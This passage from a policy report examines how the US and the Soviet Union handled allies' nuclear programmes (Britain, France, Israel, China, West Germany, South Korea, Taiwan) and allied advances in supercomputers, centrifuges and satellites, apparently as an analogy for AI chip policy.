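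American policy changed under Richard Nixon, and the United States began secretly helping the French programme. The public learned of this in 1989, when Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, revealed it in the magazine *Foreign Policy* after interviewing more than a hundred former officials. Official papers later confirmed his main claims but corrected some details. For instance, his sources dated the help from 1973, but Nixon made the basic decision in February 1970, after meeting President Georges Pompidou.

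In 1971 Nixon approved "minimal aid" to make existing French missiles more reliable, along with talks on nuclear safety, but no help with new missiles. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, was reluctant to share a star-based navigation system because it might make French missiles accurate enough to hit Soviet military targets. The French thought the advice saved them time and money. In 1973 Nixon approved more help, including information on protecting missiles and warheads from the effects of nuclear explosions, and France asked for help with the weapons themselves.

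The law still barred the United States from giving France weapon designs, so the two governments discussed "negative guidance". French scientists would describe what they planned to do, and the Americans would tell them if they were on the wrong track. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought this would not need approval from Congress. Ullman's sources said the Americans did give such advice. The declassified papers confirm that France asked for it, but in 1975 American officials were still telling the French that the law was an obstacle. It is unclear when the advice began.

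Nixon and Kissinger believed that a better French force would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union, but Kissinger also wanted influence over French policy, telling colleagues that the "real quid pro quo is the basic orientation of French policy". He hoped that France's rivalry with Britain would keep Europe from uniting against the United States, and he planned to release information slowly so that the French would keep wanting more. When the two governments disagreed over the Middle East war of October 1973, the newest French requests stalled, but help that Nixon had already approved continued. On the five-step scale this was assistance with conditions, although the conditions were informal and Kissinger did not state them explicitly to the French.

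Both governments had reasons to keep the programme secret. Other allies might have asked for the same help, and American officials worried about their commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a 1968 agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For France, the programme was hard to reconcile with its claims of nuclear independence, as WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* points out. When the story came out, the French defence ministry admitted to receiving technical help but denied any dependence on foreign technology, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported.

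Badalassi and Gloriant call the French idea of a fully recovered independence partly illusory. That seems fair for the alliance as a whole, because France still benefited from the American forces in Germany. The French claim is stronger for the weapons. France built its first warheads and missiles before the American help arrived, and it can maintain its arsenal today without American technology, which Lanoszka thinks Britain can't do.

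### Israel

American officials learned of the Israeli reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, about two months before Kennedy took office in January 1961. Israel was building it with French help and said it was for peaceful purposes. Israel let American scientists visit in 1961 and 1962, but the visits added to American suspicions. *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, by Cohen and Burr, describes the visits as stage-managed.

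The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, has collected the letters that followed. In January 1963 American intelligence estimated that Israel's Dimona reactor could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the CIA's estimates, predicted that a nuclear-armed Israel would be tougher with its neighbours and press Washington to accept its weapons. He expected Arab governments to blame the United States and turn to the Soviet Union. Kennedy's advisers therefore worried less that Israel would threaten the United States than that it might damage American relations with other countries.

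In April Kennedy demanded inspections every six months. Between less frequent visits, Israel could have removed reactor fuel to obtain plutonium suitable for weapons. David Ben-Gurion, the Israeli prime minister, tried to turn the discussion to Israel's security and asked for an outside guarantee. Kennedy refused because a guarantee would have harmed American relations with Arab states. He was asking Israel to give up a weapon without offering the protection that the United States usually gave allies in exchange.

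Ben-Gurion resigned before receiving Kennedy's harshest letter, so in July the American ambassador gave a nearly identical one to his successor, Levi Eshkol. In it, Kennedy warned that American support for Israel "could be seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. The National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* calls these demands unprecedented, since the United States had not helped to build Dimona and Israel had broken no agreement. Kennedy was trying to attach conditions, and he backed them with a threat usually associated with prevention.

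Eshkol took more than six weeks to answer. He accepted regular visits in principle but would not commit to two a year. American scientists made six visits between 1964 and 1969, which had little effect, and Israel developed its weapons during the same decade. Some officials had foreseen that the visits Kennedy won might not reveal whether Israel was building a bomb. An American atomic energy official warned that without access to internal records, the visitors could not prove that Israel was keeping nuclear material out of weapons. Another official wondered whether Israel might build a bomb somewhere other than Dimona.

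When Nixon took office in 1969, Israel had the bomb or was very close to it. According to The Washington Times (2009), a memorandum to Nixon that July predicted Israel would have ten nuclear-armed missiles by the end of 1970. Burr and Cohen (2014) found that nearly all senior American officials thought the programme dangerous. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned that failing to act would "involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

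The United States had some leverage because Israel was waiting for the Phantom fighters it had ordered. In the contract, Israel had promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region. But according to a Kissinger memorandum reported by Ynetnews, the Israelis took this to mean that they could own such weapons if they did not test, deploy or announce them. Kissinger thought public knowledge of the weapons would be almost as dangerous as the weapons themselves, because it might draw in the Soviet Union.

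Nixon chose to accept Israel's nuclear weapons. He met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, on 26 September 1969, and no written record of the meeting is available. The National Security Archive infers from later documents that Meir promised not to test a weapon, declare it or make it visible. The White House then stopped pressing Israel. In February 1970 the Israeli ambassador told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the White House later ended the visits to Dimona. It did not tell lower-level officials, who still expected visits to resume in May, according to the History News Network. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress with certainty that Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence agencies were convinced that it did.

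The United States had come to tolerate Israel's nuclear weapons on condition that Israel stay quiet about them. Staying quiet did little to weaken Israel militarily, and it meant the United States did not have to choose publicly between punishing a friend and defending that friend's bomb.

### China

The Soviet Union did almost the reverse with China, helping first and refusing later. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to explain why. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was reluctant to share nuclear technology. But in 1954 he was competing for power after Stalin's death and wanted the support of China's leader, Mao Zedong, so he agreed to help with peaceful nuclear research. In June 1957 his rivals tried to remove him, and Mao backed him again. On 15 October the Soviet Union signed a secret agreement to help China build nuclear weapons.

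An older account by Victor Gobarev attributes the decision to Khrushchev's romantic belief in world revolution. The timing favours Shen and Xia's explanation, because Moscow had put off or only partly met Chinese requests for more than a year, then agreed within weeks of Mao's support. But they infer the bargain from the sequence of events, and ideology could have made it easier for Khrushchev to accept.

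Under the agreement, Moscow promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb, blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and missiles. Between 640 and more than 1,000 Soviet specialists worked on the Chinese programme, depending on whether one uses Russian or Chinese figures. But Soviet leaders let their experts explain only a bomb design from 1951, and the first ballistic missile they supplied had already left Soviet service. Nie Rongzhen, who led the Chinese side, concluded that Moscow wanted to keep China well behind.

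Relations between China and the Soviet Union worsened in 1958. That summer China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. The Soviet Union publicly promised to protect China during the crisis, and Khrushchev feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. China also delayed handing over an American Sidewinder missile that had landed without exploding. When the Soviets finally received it, an important part of its guidance system was missing.

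Soviet officials began to stall on delivering the model bomb. They asked China to build a secure storeroom, then said it was not secure enough. The model sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for months. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it would suspend delivery for about two years, because news of the transfer might wreck talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. It added that China would not need the model sooner, since China had not yet produced the material for a bomb.

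The letter cited the test-ban talks as the reason for the Soviet decision. Those talks were under way, and China had declined to support the Soviet position on them. But the decision owed at least as much to distrust. After the Jinmen crisis, Khrushchev had already decided that unless relations improved, the later China mastered the technology, the better.

Moscow did not at first intend a complete break. In February 1959 it had agreed to sell China naval vessels and missiles, and it sent more defence specialists that September. But after further quarrels, it withdrew all its nuclear specialists by August 1960. Only nine of the thirty nuclear plants and other industrial projects it had promised were complete, and nine had to close for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

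China named its first bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter, and tested the bomb on 16 October 1964. Shen and Xia think losing Soviet help probably delayed the test, but that China could not have tested a bomb by 1964 without the earlier help.

### Did acceptance come only after success?

| Ally | Patron's response before the ally had a weapon | Response afterwards | What the patron obtained |
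|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Assisted until 1945, then obstructed | Assisted with conditions from the late 1950s | British reliance on American missiles, and a role for them in NATO |
| France | Mostly tolerated, with little help | Obstructed in the 1960s, then gave limited help from 1971 | Some influence, but no formal concession |
| Israel | Attached conditions, backed by a threat | Tolerated from 1969, on condition of silence | No test and no announcement |
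| China | Assisted until 1958, then obstructed | Did not resume its help | Almost nothing |

In all three American cases, Washington accepted an independent weapon only when the ally had built one or was very close. It signed the Mutual Defence Agreement nearly six years after Britain's first test, and Nixon decided to help France ten years after France's. Israel reached its understanding with Nixon a year or two after it probably got its first usable weapon. The 1943 Quebec Agreement is not really an exception, because the United States was helping to build a joint weapon on American soil, not a British one.

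A successful test did not by itself win a patron's help. American policy towards France became stricter after the French test, and China's test did not restore Soviet help. For Washington to help Britain and France, it also had to believe that a stronger ally would be useful against the Soviet Union. By helping an ally that already has a weapon, a patron can make that weapon more useful to the alliance or gain some influence over it.

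Before these allies succeeded in building nuclear weapons, their patrons behaved more as realists would expect than as liberals would. The United States and Britain had just won a war together, but the United States withheld its most useful knowledge as soon as Britain planned to make its own plutonium. American pressure on Israel peaked as the Dimona reactor neared completion. The Soviet Union also tightened its restrictions as China got closer to a bomb, although the Jinmen crisis makes it hard to separate fear of Chinese strength from anger at Chinese behaviour.

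Liberals can point to how gently the United States treated Britain. It refused to help Britain's nuclear programme but did not try to break it, and it shared its most closely guarded weapon designs when the Soviet threat appeared to grow after Sputnik. A realist would have expected the United States to ask more of Britain and withhold those designs. Friendship seems to have affected how hard the United States resisted and how completely it later gave way, but the United States still refused to help when Britain most needed it.

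What each patron got in return depended largely on what its ally still needed. Britain needed missiles, so it accepted lasting dependence on the United States. Israel wanted aircraft and diplomatic support, and in exchange it kept silent about its nuclear weapons. France needed less, and Kissinger got only a chance to influence its policy, which did not prevent the quarrel of 1973. Moscow wanted China to consult it before taking military risks and to support its position on nuclear testing, but it had little left to offer after withdrawing its help. A Soviet diplomat in Beijing, Aleksei Brezhnev, later called the refusal to deliver the model bomb a "blunder", because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and deprived Moscow of its leverage.

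## Which allies gave up nuclear weapons programmes, and why?

West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan all moved towards nuclear weapons while relying on the United States for their defence, and all three stopped before building any. American officials put pressure on each of them, but scholars disagree about how much that pressure contributed to their decisions to stop. If it contributed a lot, Washington has a practical way to stop an ally's project.

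### West Germany

In 1954 Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, promised not to develop nuclear weapons on West German soil. *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) describes this as a precondition for rearming and joining NATO. The promise did not cover weapons built in another country, and within three years Adenauer was considering this.

Adenauer had reasons to doubt American protection. In 1955 the NATO exercise Carte Blanche simulated a nuclear war on alliance territory, with more than five million West German casualties. Eisenhower was trying to save money by relying more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers, and American newspapers reported plans for large troop withdrawals from Europe. Lanoszka thinks the prospect of withdrawals did most to push Adenauer towards a bomb. He argues that allies judge a guarantee chiefly by the troops the patron keeps on their territory. Those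 troops can slow an invasion until help arrives, and an enemy can't easily attack the ally without attacking them too. A promise of nuclear retaliation is less convincing by itself, because the patron might not risk its own cities.

By December 1957 West Germany had quietly begun a joint nuclear weapons project with France and Italy. American officials knew that the three governments were collaborating, but not how far the work involved nuclear weapons. The project ended because Charles de Gaulle cancelled it in June 1958, soon after returning to power in France, not because of American pressure. West Germany did not start another. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, Eisenhower would not have objected to a West German bomb, on the principle of "one main enemy at a time".

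Kennedy objected to a West German weapons programme. In November 1961 he asked Adenauer whether the 1954 promise still held. Adenauer said it did, but only as long as circumstances stayed the same. The following September Kennedy told the British defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, that if West Germany began a weapons programme, the United States would have to reconsider stationing forces in Europe and might even have to "haul out". That is a threat of abandonment, but Kennedy made it to a British minister, so it does not show what the West Germans heard. In February 1963 their defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, assured Kennedy that West Germany would not go on any nuclear "adventures". But in a memorandum to senior officials that month, *President Kennedy to Honorable William Tyler* (1963), Kennedy doubted that the country would keep Adenauer's promise.

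American fears of a West German bomb went well beyond what West Germany was doing. In July 1962 the American embassy in Bonn found no deliberate intention to start a programme, and an intelligence estimate in June 1963 found no sign of plans for an independent capability. American officials worried mainly about latency, the ability of a country without nuclear weapons to build one quickly. West Germany was developing a large nuclear power industry, and a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel can supply bombs as well as power stations. By 1966, according to the National Security Archive, American intelligence thought West Germany could produce enough material for a weapon within two years.

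The United States also promoted the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear weapons and multinational crews, partly to give West Germany a limited say over nuclear weapons without a bomb of its own. The Soviet Union and several US allies disliked the idea. Once the United States dropped it, the two superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

West German conservatives feared that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would leave their country defenceless against the Soviet Union, and Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved it. Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat, succeeded Kiesinger in 1969 and signed the treaty that November. West Germany kept its nuclear industry. By 1976 it was operating seven power reactors, could enrich uranium and separate plutonium, and had upset the US government by selling sensitive nuclear technology to Brazil.

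### South Korea

In 1970 the Nixon administration announced that it would withdraw about 20,000 troops from South Korea, after barely consulting the South Korean government. South Korea shared a land border with a hostile North Korea, and Lanoszka traces President Park Chung-hee's nuclear programme directly to the decision to withdraw.

Park needed plutonium, so in 1975 South Korea contracted with a French company for a reprocessing plant, which would separate it from used reactor fuel. South Korea was also negotiating with Canada for a research reactor like the one that had made the plutonium for India's first nuclear test in May 1974. That test led American officials to examine such purchases more closely. By early 1975 they had concluded that South Korea was in the first stages of a weapons programme and might have a few weapons within about ten years.

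The United States and Canada first pressed South Korea to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in April 1975. But the treaty allows reprocessing if inspectors can check the material, so South Korea could still buy the French plant.

Later that year American officials increased the pressure. South Korea wanted American reactors and loans for the many nuclear power stations it planned to build, and Washington held up the financing for one. In December the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, told the South Korean government that buying the French plant would endanger nuclear cooperation and the wider political and security partnership with the United States. If it gave up the plant, American help with civil nuclear technology would continue. Washington also approached the French, who agreed not to oppose a cancellation. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976, before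 France had built anything. A later CIA study found that Park suspended the weapons project itself in December 1976.

The problem returned when Jimmy Carter, who had campaigned on withdrawing all American ground troops from South Korea, became president in 1977. That year a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could offer South Korea the same "nuclear umbrella" as Japan. South Korea already had that protection, as well as American nuclear weapons on its soil, and the ambassador complained to Washington about the ignorance of senior South Koreans. The exchange fits Lanoszka's view that withdrawing troops can make an ally doubt a nuclear promise that has not changed.

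Carter eventually abandoned the plan, but South Korea kept breaking nuclear inspection rules into the early 1980s. In 1982 its scientists secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. The government disclosed this only in 2004.

### Taiwan

Taiwan began its programme in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. It bought a research reactor from Canada, again of the type India used, and started it up in 1973. When Taiwan tried to buy a reprocessing plant from a West German company, the United States objected and the sale fell through. Taiwan then built its own small reprocessing laboratory.

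In 1976 American officials suspected that Taiwan was secretly separating plutonium, or preparing to. The premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised in September that it would not. After further suspicious activity, Washington demanded in 1977 that Taiwan dismantle the laboratory and shut down the reactor until the two governments agreed on how to run it safely. Taiwan was building power stations that needed American reactors and fuel, and it gave way after American officials made clear that this cooperation was at risk.

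Nixon began improving relations with China to exploit its split with the Soviet Union. As the United States and China grew closer, Taiwan had more reason to fear abandonment and to want its own bomb. Washington also became keener to stop the programme, because a Taiwanese bomb could have wrecked the new relationship. The United States recognised the Chinese government in January 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later.

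By 1987 Taiwan was again working on a way to separate plutonium. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, had been passing information to the CIA, and in January 1988 he left for the United States. Chiang, by then president, died the same month. The Reagan administration quickly pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to shut the reactor for good, and Lee agreed.

Taiwan was no longer a treaty ally by 1988, but it still relied on the United States for arms. American pressure worked in the 1970s and again in 1988, though Taiwan did not keep its earlier promises. In 1988 the United States also had a spy near the top of the programme.

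### Do threats of abandonment work?

A security guarantee by itself may not keep an ally from seeking nuclear weapons. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues from the West German case that the patron may also have to make the guarantee conditional, threatening to withdraw its protection if the ally goes ahead and promising to maintain it if the ally stops. An ally in a dangerous region can never be sure that its patron will still defend it in twenty years, so it has reason to want both the guarantee and its own weapons. Gerzhoy expects the threat and promise to work when the ally depends heavily on the patron's armed forces.

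The political scientist Nicholas Miller found this argument largely convincing. In *Article Review 50* (2016), he pointed out that it would explain why twelve of the twenty-seven states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Some of the twelve had large American garrisons, so reassurance should have worked there if it were enough on its own.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), ask whether a state has both the willingness and the opportunity to build a bomb. It is willing if it faces a serious threat that its allies do not reliably cover. It has the opportunity if its own strength or a powerful ally's protection keeps enemies from attacking before it finishes. A weak ally may therefore need its patron's protection while it builds the bomb, and the patron can press it to stop by threatening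 to withdraw. A stronger ally could build one without that protection, so the patron has to offer more reassurance to dissuade it.

Miller objects that their theory can't explain why West Germany wanted the bomb at all. The United States shared West Germany's only serious threat, the Soviet Union, kept hundreds of thousands of troops in the country, and gave West German forces physical access to American nuclear weapons there. The objection is fair if sharing a threat is enough to make a patron reliable. But Adenauer could agree with Washington about the Soviet danger and still doubt that an American president would risk New York to defend Hamburg.

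Lanoszka disagrees with Gerzhoy because he thinks threats of abandonment backfire. Such a threat might still work, though, because a bomb takes years to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ally sees a 60 per cent chance that its patron would defend it in a war. After the threat, it puts the chance at 50 per cent if it gives up the project and 10 per cent if it carries on. If the bomb is five years away, giving up is safer for those five years. But the ally now trusts its patron less, so it has more reason to try again in secret. South Korea and Taiwan both returned to forbidden work after giving in, so Gerzhoy may be right about why allies stop, and Lanoszka about why they later resume.

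The evidence for coercion is weaker for West Germany. France ended the only joint weapons project, and West Germany signed the treaty after a change of government. Lanoszka attributes West Germany's decisions on the treaty to domestic politics, and finds that Washington had trouble using its economic power to get agreements from Bonn in the 1960s. American pressure may still explain why West Germany did not start again after 1958, since its leaders knew how much they relied on American troops. Miller adds that they seem to have considered nuclear weapons again when the United States gave up the Multilateral Force. That suggests the offers mattered as well as the threats, but it is hard to say how many troops or how much consultation would have been enough.

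The Asian cases give more support to Lanoszka's claim that economic and technological dependence is the patron's best tool. He expects it to work especially well when the patron can directly block credit and equipment for nuclear work, as Washington did with South Korea's reactor loan. A civil nuclear industry can therefore make an ally easier to stop, even though it brings the ally technically closer to a bomb. Miller similarly finds that nuclear energy programmes make secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more damaging.

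The South Korean case can't settle the dispute, however, because Sneider used both kinds of dependence as leverage. Park gave up the French plant when he stood to lose American reactors and the security partnership together, so there is no way to tell which loss worried him more. Lanoszka adds that the programme was still primitive, which made South Korea an easy target.

### The allies that never started

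American pressure has failed to stop most nuclear programmes already under way. In a review of Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann cites Miller's count that sanctions stopped only three of twenty-two such programmes (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019, *Roundtable XI-9*). Miller thinks this figure leaves out most of the effect of sanctions, because governments that expect to suffer badly from them do not start programmes.

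Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested whether the threat of American sanctions deters countries from seeking nuclear weapons. He used a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, his own data on American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He measured a country's dependence on the United States by its trade, the economic and military aid it received, and the American troops it hosted. He then compared the years before and after 1976, when Congress began passing laws that threatened to cut off aid to countries seeking the bomb. After 1976, countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Those that still did were mostly isolated countries with little to lose, such as Iran and Iraq, and sanctions rarely stopped them. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980,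 but only a couple did so in the following decades, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

Miller argues that South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under US pressure because they had underestimated the risk of punishment. Both started before the new laws, when the United States had rarely punished any country for seeking nuclear weapons.

Sanctions can work well and still appear to fail. Suppose ten countries want the bomb, and eight of them depend heavily on the United States. If all ten believe the threat of sanctions, those eight never start, while the other two start and ignore the sanctions. Anyone counting only the programmes under way would see sanctions fail both times, although the threat had stopped eight of the ten countries. But the record would look the same if those eight had never wanted the bomb.

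Miller's comparison over time helps with this problem, because dependent countries did start programmes before the mid-1970s. If they stopped doing so when the threat became credible, the threat is a plausible cause. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty also came into force in 1970, and in the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. The treaty gave American pressure a legal basis, since Washington could tell an ally to keep its treaty commitment instead of asking for a favour. Inspectors could also check whether the ally was complying.

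Fuhrmann wondered whether Miller's statistics might credit American sanctions with some of the treaty's effect. Miller had already included each country's ratification in one version of the analysis, and both ratification and dependence on the United States still reduced the odds of pursuing the bomb. Including ratification does not account for the treaty's full effect, because its existence changed expectations even for countries outside it. Miller replied that the treaty alone had not been enough, since Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976. He also doubted that export limits could explain why only countries aligned with the United States stopped starting new programmes.

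Those replies make it unlikely that the treaty or the export limits explain everything, but they do less to rule out the possibility that dependent countries had other reasons for restraint. A government that trades heavily with the United States usually trades heavily with others too, and may avoid the bomb because its growth plans rely on good relations with all of them. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, noted that Miller often infers what governments thought of American threats from what they then did. Taiwan, for instance, might have believed the threats but carried on because it expected to keep its work hidden. Miller accepted that more evidence from inside those governments would help.

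Domestic politics explains some restraint. Australia tried to get nuclear weapons partly because it doubted that the United States would defend it, but cancelled the project after the Labor Party came to power. Lanoszka thinks Norway held back largely for domestic reasons. In West Germany, a large protest movement campaigned against American nuclear weapons in the late 1950s. American influence may still have mattered in these cases, since having American troops nearby could have made restraint easier for voters and parties.

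Scholars also disagree about how consistently the United States applied that pressure. The historian Jayita Sarkar pointed to the exceptions Washington made after 1976, most obviously for Pakistan during the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and argued that economic decline had weakened the United States' hold on its allies. Lanoszka doubts that other countries learned much from the South Korean and Taiwanese cases, because the United States handled both quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan. But the new laws were public, so an ally could see that it might lose American aid without knowing about Sneider's warnings.

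Even a list of programmes that did start depends on what counts as a programme. Lanoszka notes that standard data sets include Indonesia because of its leaders' statements, but leave out Japan, Italy and West Germany, which worked to acquire the technology while avoiding international scrutiny. A researcher who counts only declared weapons projects will find less allied interest in nuclear weapons and fewer cases in which pressure did not fully achieve its aim.

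Miller's results make it likely that the threat of losing American support prevented some programmes, but they can't show how many. They also support Lanoszka's claim that preventing a programme is easier than ending one. *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (Miller, 2024) says that Washington generally managed its allies' interest in the bomb by combining coercion with reassurance, the two tools scholars had argued over.

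### Why these three stopped when others went ahead

Britain, France and Israel faced American resistance too, but they built their weapons anyway.

| Ally | How far it had got when American pressure peaked | What it needed from the United States | American interests at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Planning its own plutonium plants, after wartime work on the bomb | Technical information, then missiles | Keep the secret, later strengthen NATO | Built the bomb |
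| France | Had already tested | Little that it could not do without | Keep NATO united, later strengthen France against Moscow | Built the bomb |
| Israel | Reactor near completion | Diplomatic support, later aircraft | Avoid a quarrel with Arab states | Built the bomb in silence |
| West Germany | A civil industry, but no weapons programme | Troops and NATO's protection | Reassure Moscow and other allies | Signed the treaty and kept its industry |
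| South Korea | Had ordered a plant, but not received it | Troops, reactors and loans | Keep Korea stable while courting China | Cancelled the plant |
| Taiwan | A reactor and small laboratories | Arms, reactors and fuel | Protect the new relationship with China | Closed the laboratory, then the reactor |

Dependence on the United States explains much of the difference. South Korea and Taiwan relied on it for both their security and their electricity plans, while France in the 1960s had a strong economy and needed little American help. But Britain depended heavily on American money after the war and still built a bomb, so dependence matters only if the patron is willing to use it. American officials did not threaten Britain's economy or its protection to stop the programme.

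Israel is a harder case. Kennedy threatened to withdraw American support, much as Sneider later did in Seoul, but he refused Israel the guarantee it had asked for, so his threat lacked the promise that Gerzhoy pairs with it. Israel also got its reactor from France before American officials knew much about it. When South Korea turned to France for its plant, Washington found out in time to intervene, and France gave up the sale.

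Timing therefore mattered as much as dependence. An ally is easiest to stop while it is waiting for equipment that the patron can block. Once it has the equipment and the trained people, the patron has to persuade it to destroy what it already owns. An ally that had ordered the chips for a frontier AI model but not yet received them would be in roughly South Korea's position in 1975.

How hard the United States pushed an ally also depended on its other aims. In the 1970s, a stronger France helped it against the Soviet Union, whereas a Taiwanese bomb would have threatened its opening to China. It could deal with West Germany's ambitions more easily by keeping troops there and offering it a say in NATO's nuclear planning. It also let West Germany keep the plants that could make bomb material, but did not give South Korea the same freedom. When Lanoszka wrote in 2018, South Korea's agreements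 with the United States still forbade it to reprocess fuel.

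## How have great powers treated allies' advances in other technologies?

Computers, satellites and chips, unlike nuclear weapons, have large civilian markets. Restricting them costs the patron's own companies sales, so a patron might be more relaxed about an ally acquiring them than about it acquiring the bomb. But an ally's success can also take customers from those companies, which gives the patron a reason to resist even when it sees no military danger. The United States has faced this choice many times since 1960, mostly with France, West Germany, Japan and the European Union.

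### Supercomputers for France

In April 1964, the Johnson administration ruled out help for French nuclear forces and had to decide which civilian goods counted as help. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* required officials to block anything likely to have a significant effect on the "timing, quality or costs" of the French effort, or to identify the United States as a major supplier. It also directed them not to restrict anything else unduly.

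Powerful computers were a difficult case because weapon designers wanted them to calculate how a warhead would explode, but weather forecasters and aircraft makers needed the same machines. That winter the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, compared two pending computer sales with a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235. In his *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, he recommended supplying the uranium, because it would make little difference to the French programme and the United States had agreed in 1959 to provide it. He was undecided about the computers. No agreement covered them, so he thought the decision depended largely on whether blocking the sales would slow the French enough to justify interfering with trade.

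According to the historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn (2013), in *Les supercalculateurs*, the United States refused an export licence in May 1965, after France's atomic energy commission became interested in the Control Data 6600, then the fastest computer in the world. Other French accounts put the refusal a year later. In October 1966 the two governments reached a compromise. The commission's civilian side could buy advanced American computers, and it got a 6600 a year later, but its weapons division still could not. France nevertheless tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. By 1969 it had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States. The Americans had obstructed one use of the technology and sold freely for the others.

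The ban on computers for weapons work weakened in the 1970s, for much the same reason that Nixon had begun helping with French missiles. Kissinger told the French that he would look favorably on a request for Control Data's next machine, the 7600, and they ordered one. IBM heard of it and protested, because officials had always told it that such sales were forbidden. American negotiators had told France in 1966 that the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere could be read as forbidding the exports. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Kissinger's advisers Lodal and Sonnenfeldt saw little basis for that reading, so the ban rested on American policy.

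In 1976 Kissinger recommended an exception in his *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He argued that the French programme was so advanced that a refusal might slow it somewhat but would not stop it, and that France could try to combine less powerful American computers it already owned instead. He also hoped that approval would make France more willing to limit exports of plants like the one it had nearly sold to South Korea. Ford marked no decision on the memorandum.

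In July 1966 de Gaulle's ministers launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry, partly in response to the American refusal. Another cause was General Electric's takeover of Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964, after which many in Paris feared that American companies would soon own the whole industry.

The plan did not produce what Washington had refused to sell. According to Mounier-Kuhn, the new company, CII, aimed to build medium-sized business computers and had only vague plans for a large one. The government had hoped that CII would become an ordinary industrial company, but the historical study *Plan Calcul* (2022) found that the state ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer. In 1976 CII merged with a French company partly owned by the American firm Honeywell. France's weapons designers, meanwhile, were still asking for American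 computers.

### Keeping the centrifuge secret

In 1960 American officials became worried about research in West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain on gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate out the lighter atoms that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. The older method of enriching uranium needed an enormous plant drawing hundreds of megawatts or more. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission which estimated that a small centrifuge plant for making weapons material would need about four megawatts, and that a country could hide one fairly easily. The study estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden might have a plant working in about five years, and a much poorer country in about eight.

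In 1954 the United States was still one of the occupying powers in West Germany, and it used that position to block the sale of three German centrifuges to Brazil. By 1960 West Germany was a sovereign ally, so the Americans had to ask. They wanted the three governments to classify the research, which meant keeping results secret and controlling exports, but they did not ask anyone to stop. The commission even considered working jointly with the Germans and Dutch.

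All three agreed, although the West Germans feared that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme. John McCone, who chaired the commission, doubted that secrecy would work but thought it "worth trying". Kleemans, a historian of physics, points out that the Dutch had asked the Americans for nuclear secrets in 1946, fourteen years before the Americans asked them to keep their own research secret.

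The secrecy rule was a light condition. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany went on to develop the centrifuge together under a treaty signed at Almelo in 1970 (UK government, *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 1971), and their company, Urenco, became a major supplier of reactor fuel. The documents Burr published are overwhelmingly about the spread of weapons. The United States also had a commercial reason to slow a cheaper enrichment method, since it sold most of the West's enriched uranium in 1960, but a secrecy rule does little to keep a competitor out of the market.

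American fears were justified. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, stole centrifuge designs for his country's weapons programme, despite the secrecy the United States had asked for. The United States still came to rely on its allies' technology. A treaty published by the Dutch government (1990) set the terms for protecting European centrifuge secrets at a planned American plant, and Urenco now enriches uranium in the United States as well as in Europe.

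### A launch with conditions

The United States was harder on European communications satellites, which were much less dangerous. In 1964 it helped set up Intelsat, an international consortium to run a single global satellite network. An American company, Comsat, managed the network and held 61 per cent of the shares, enough to veto any decision. A directive of September 1965 barred American agencies from giving other countries significant help with communications satellites outside Intelsat.

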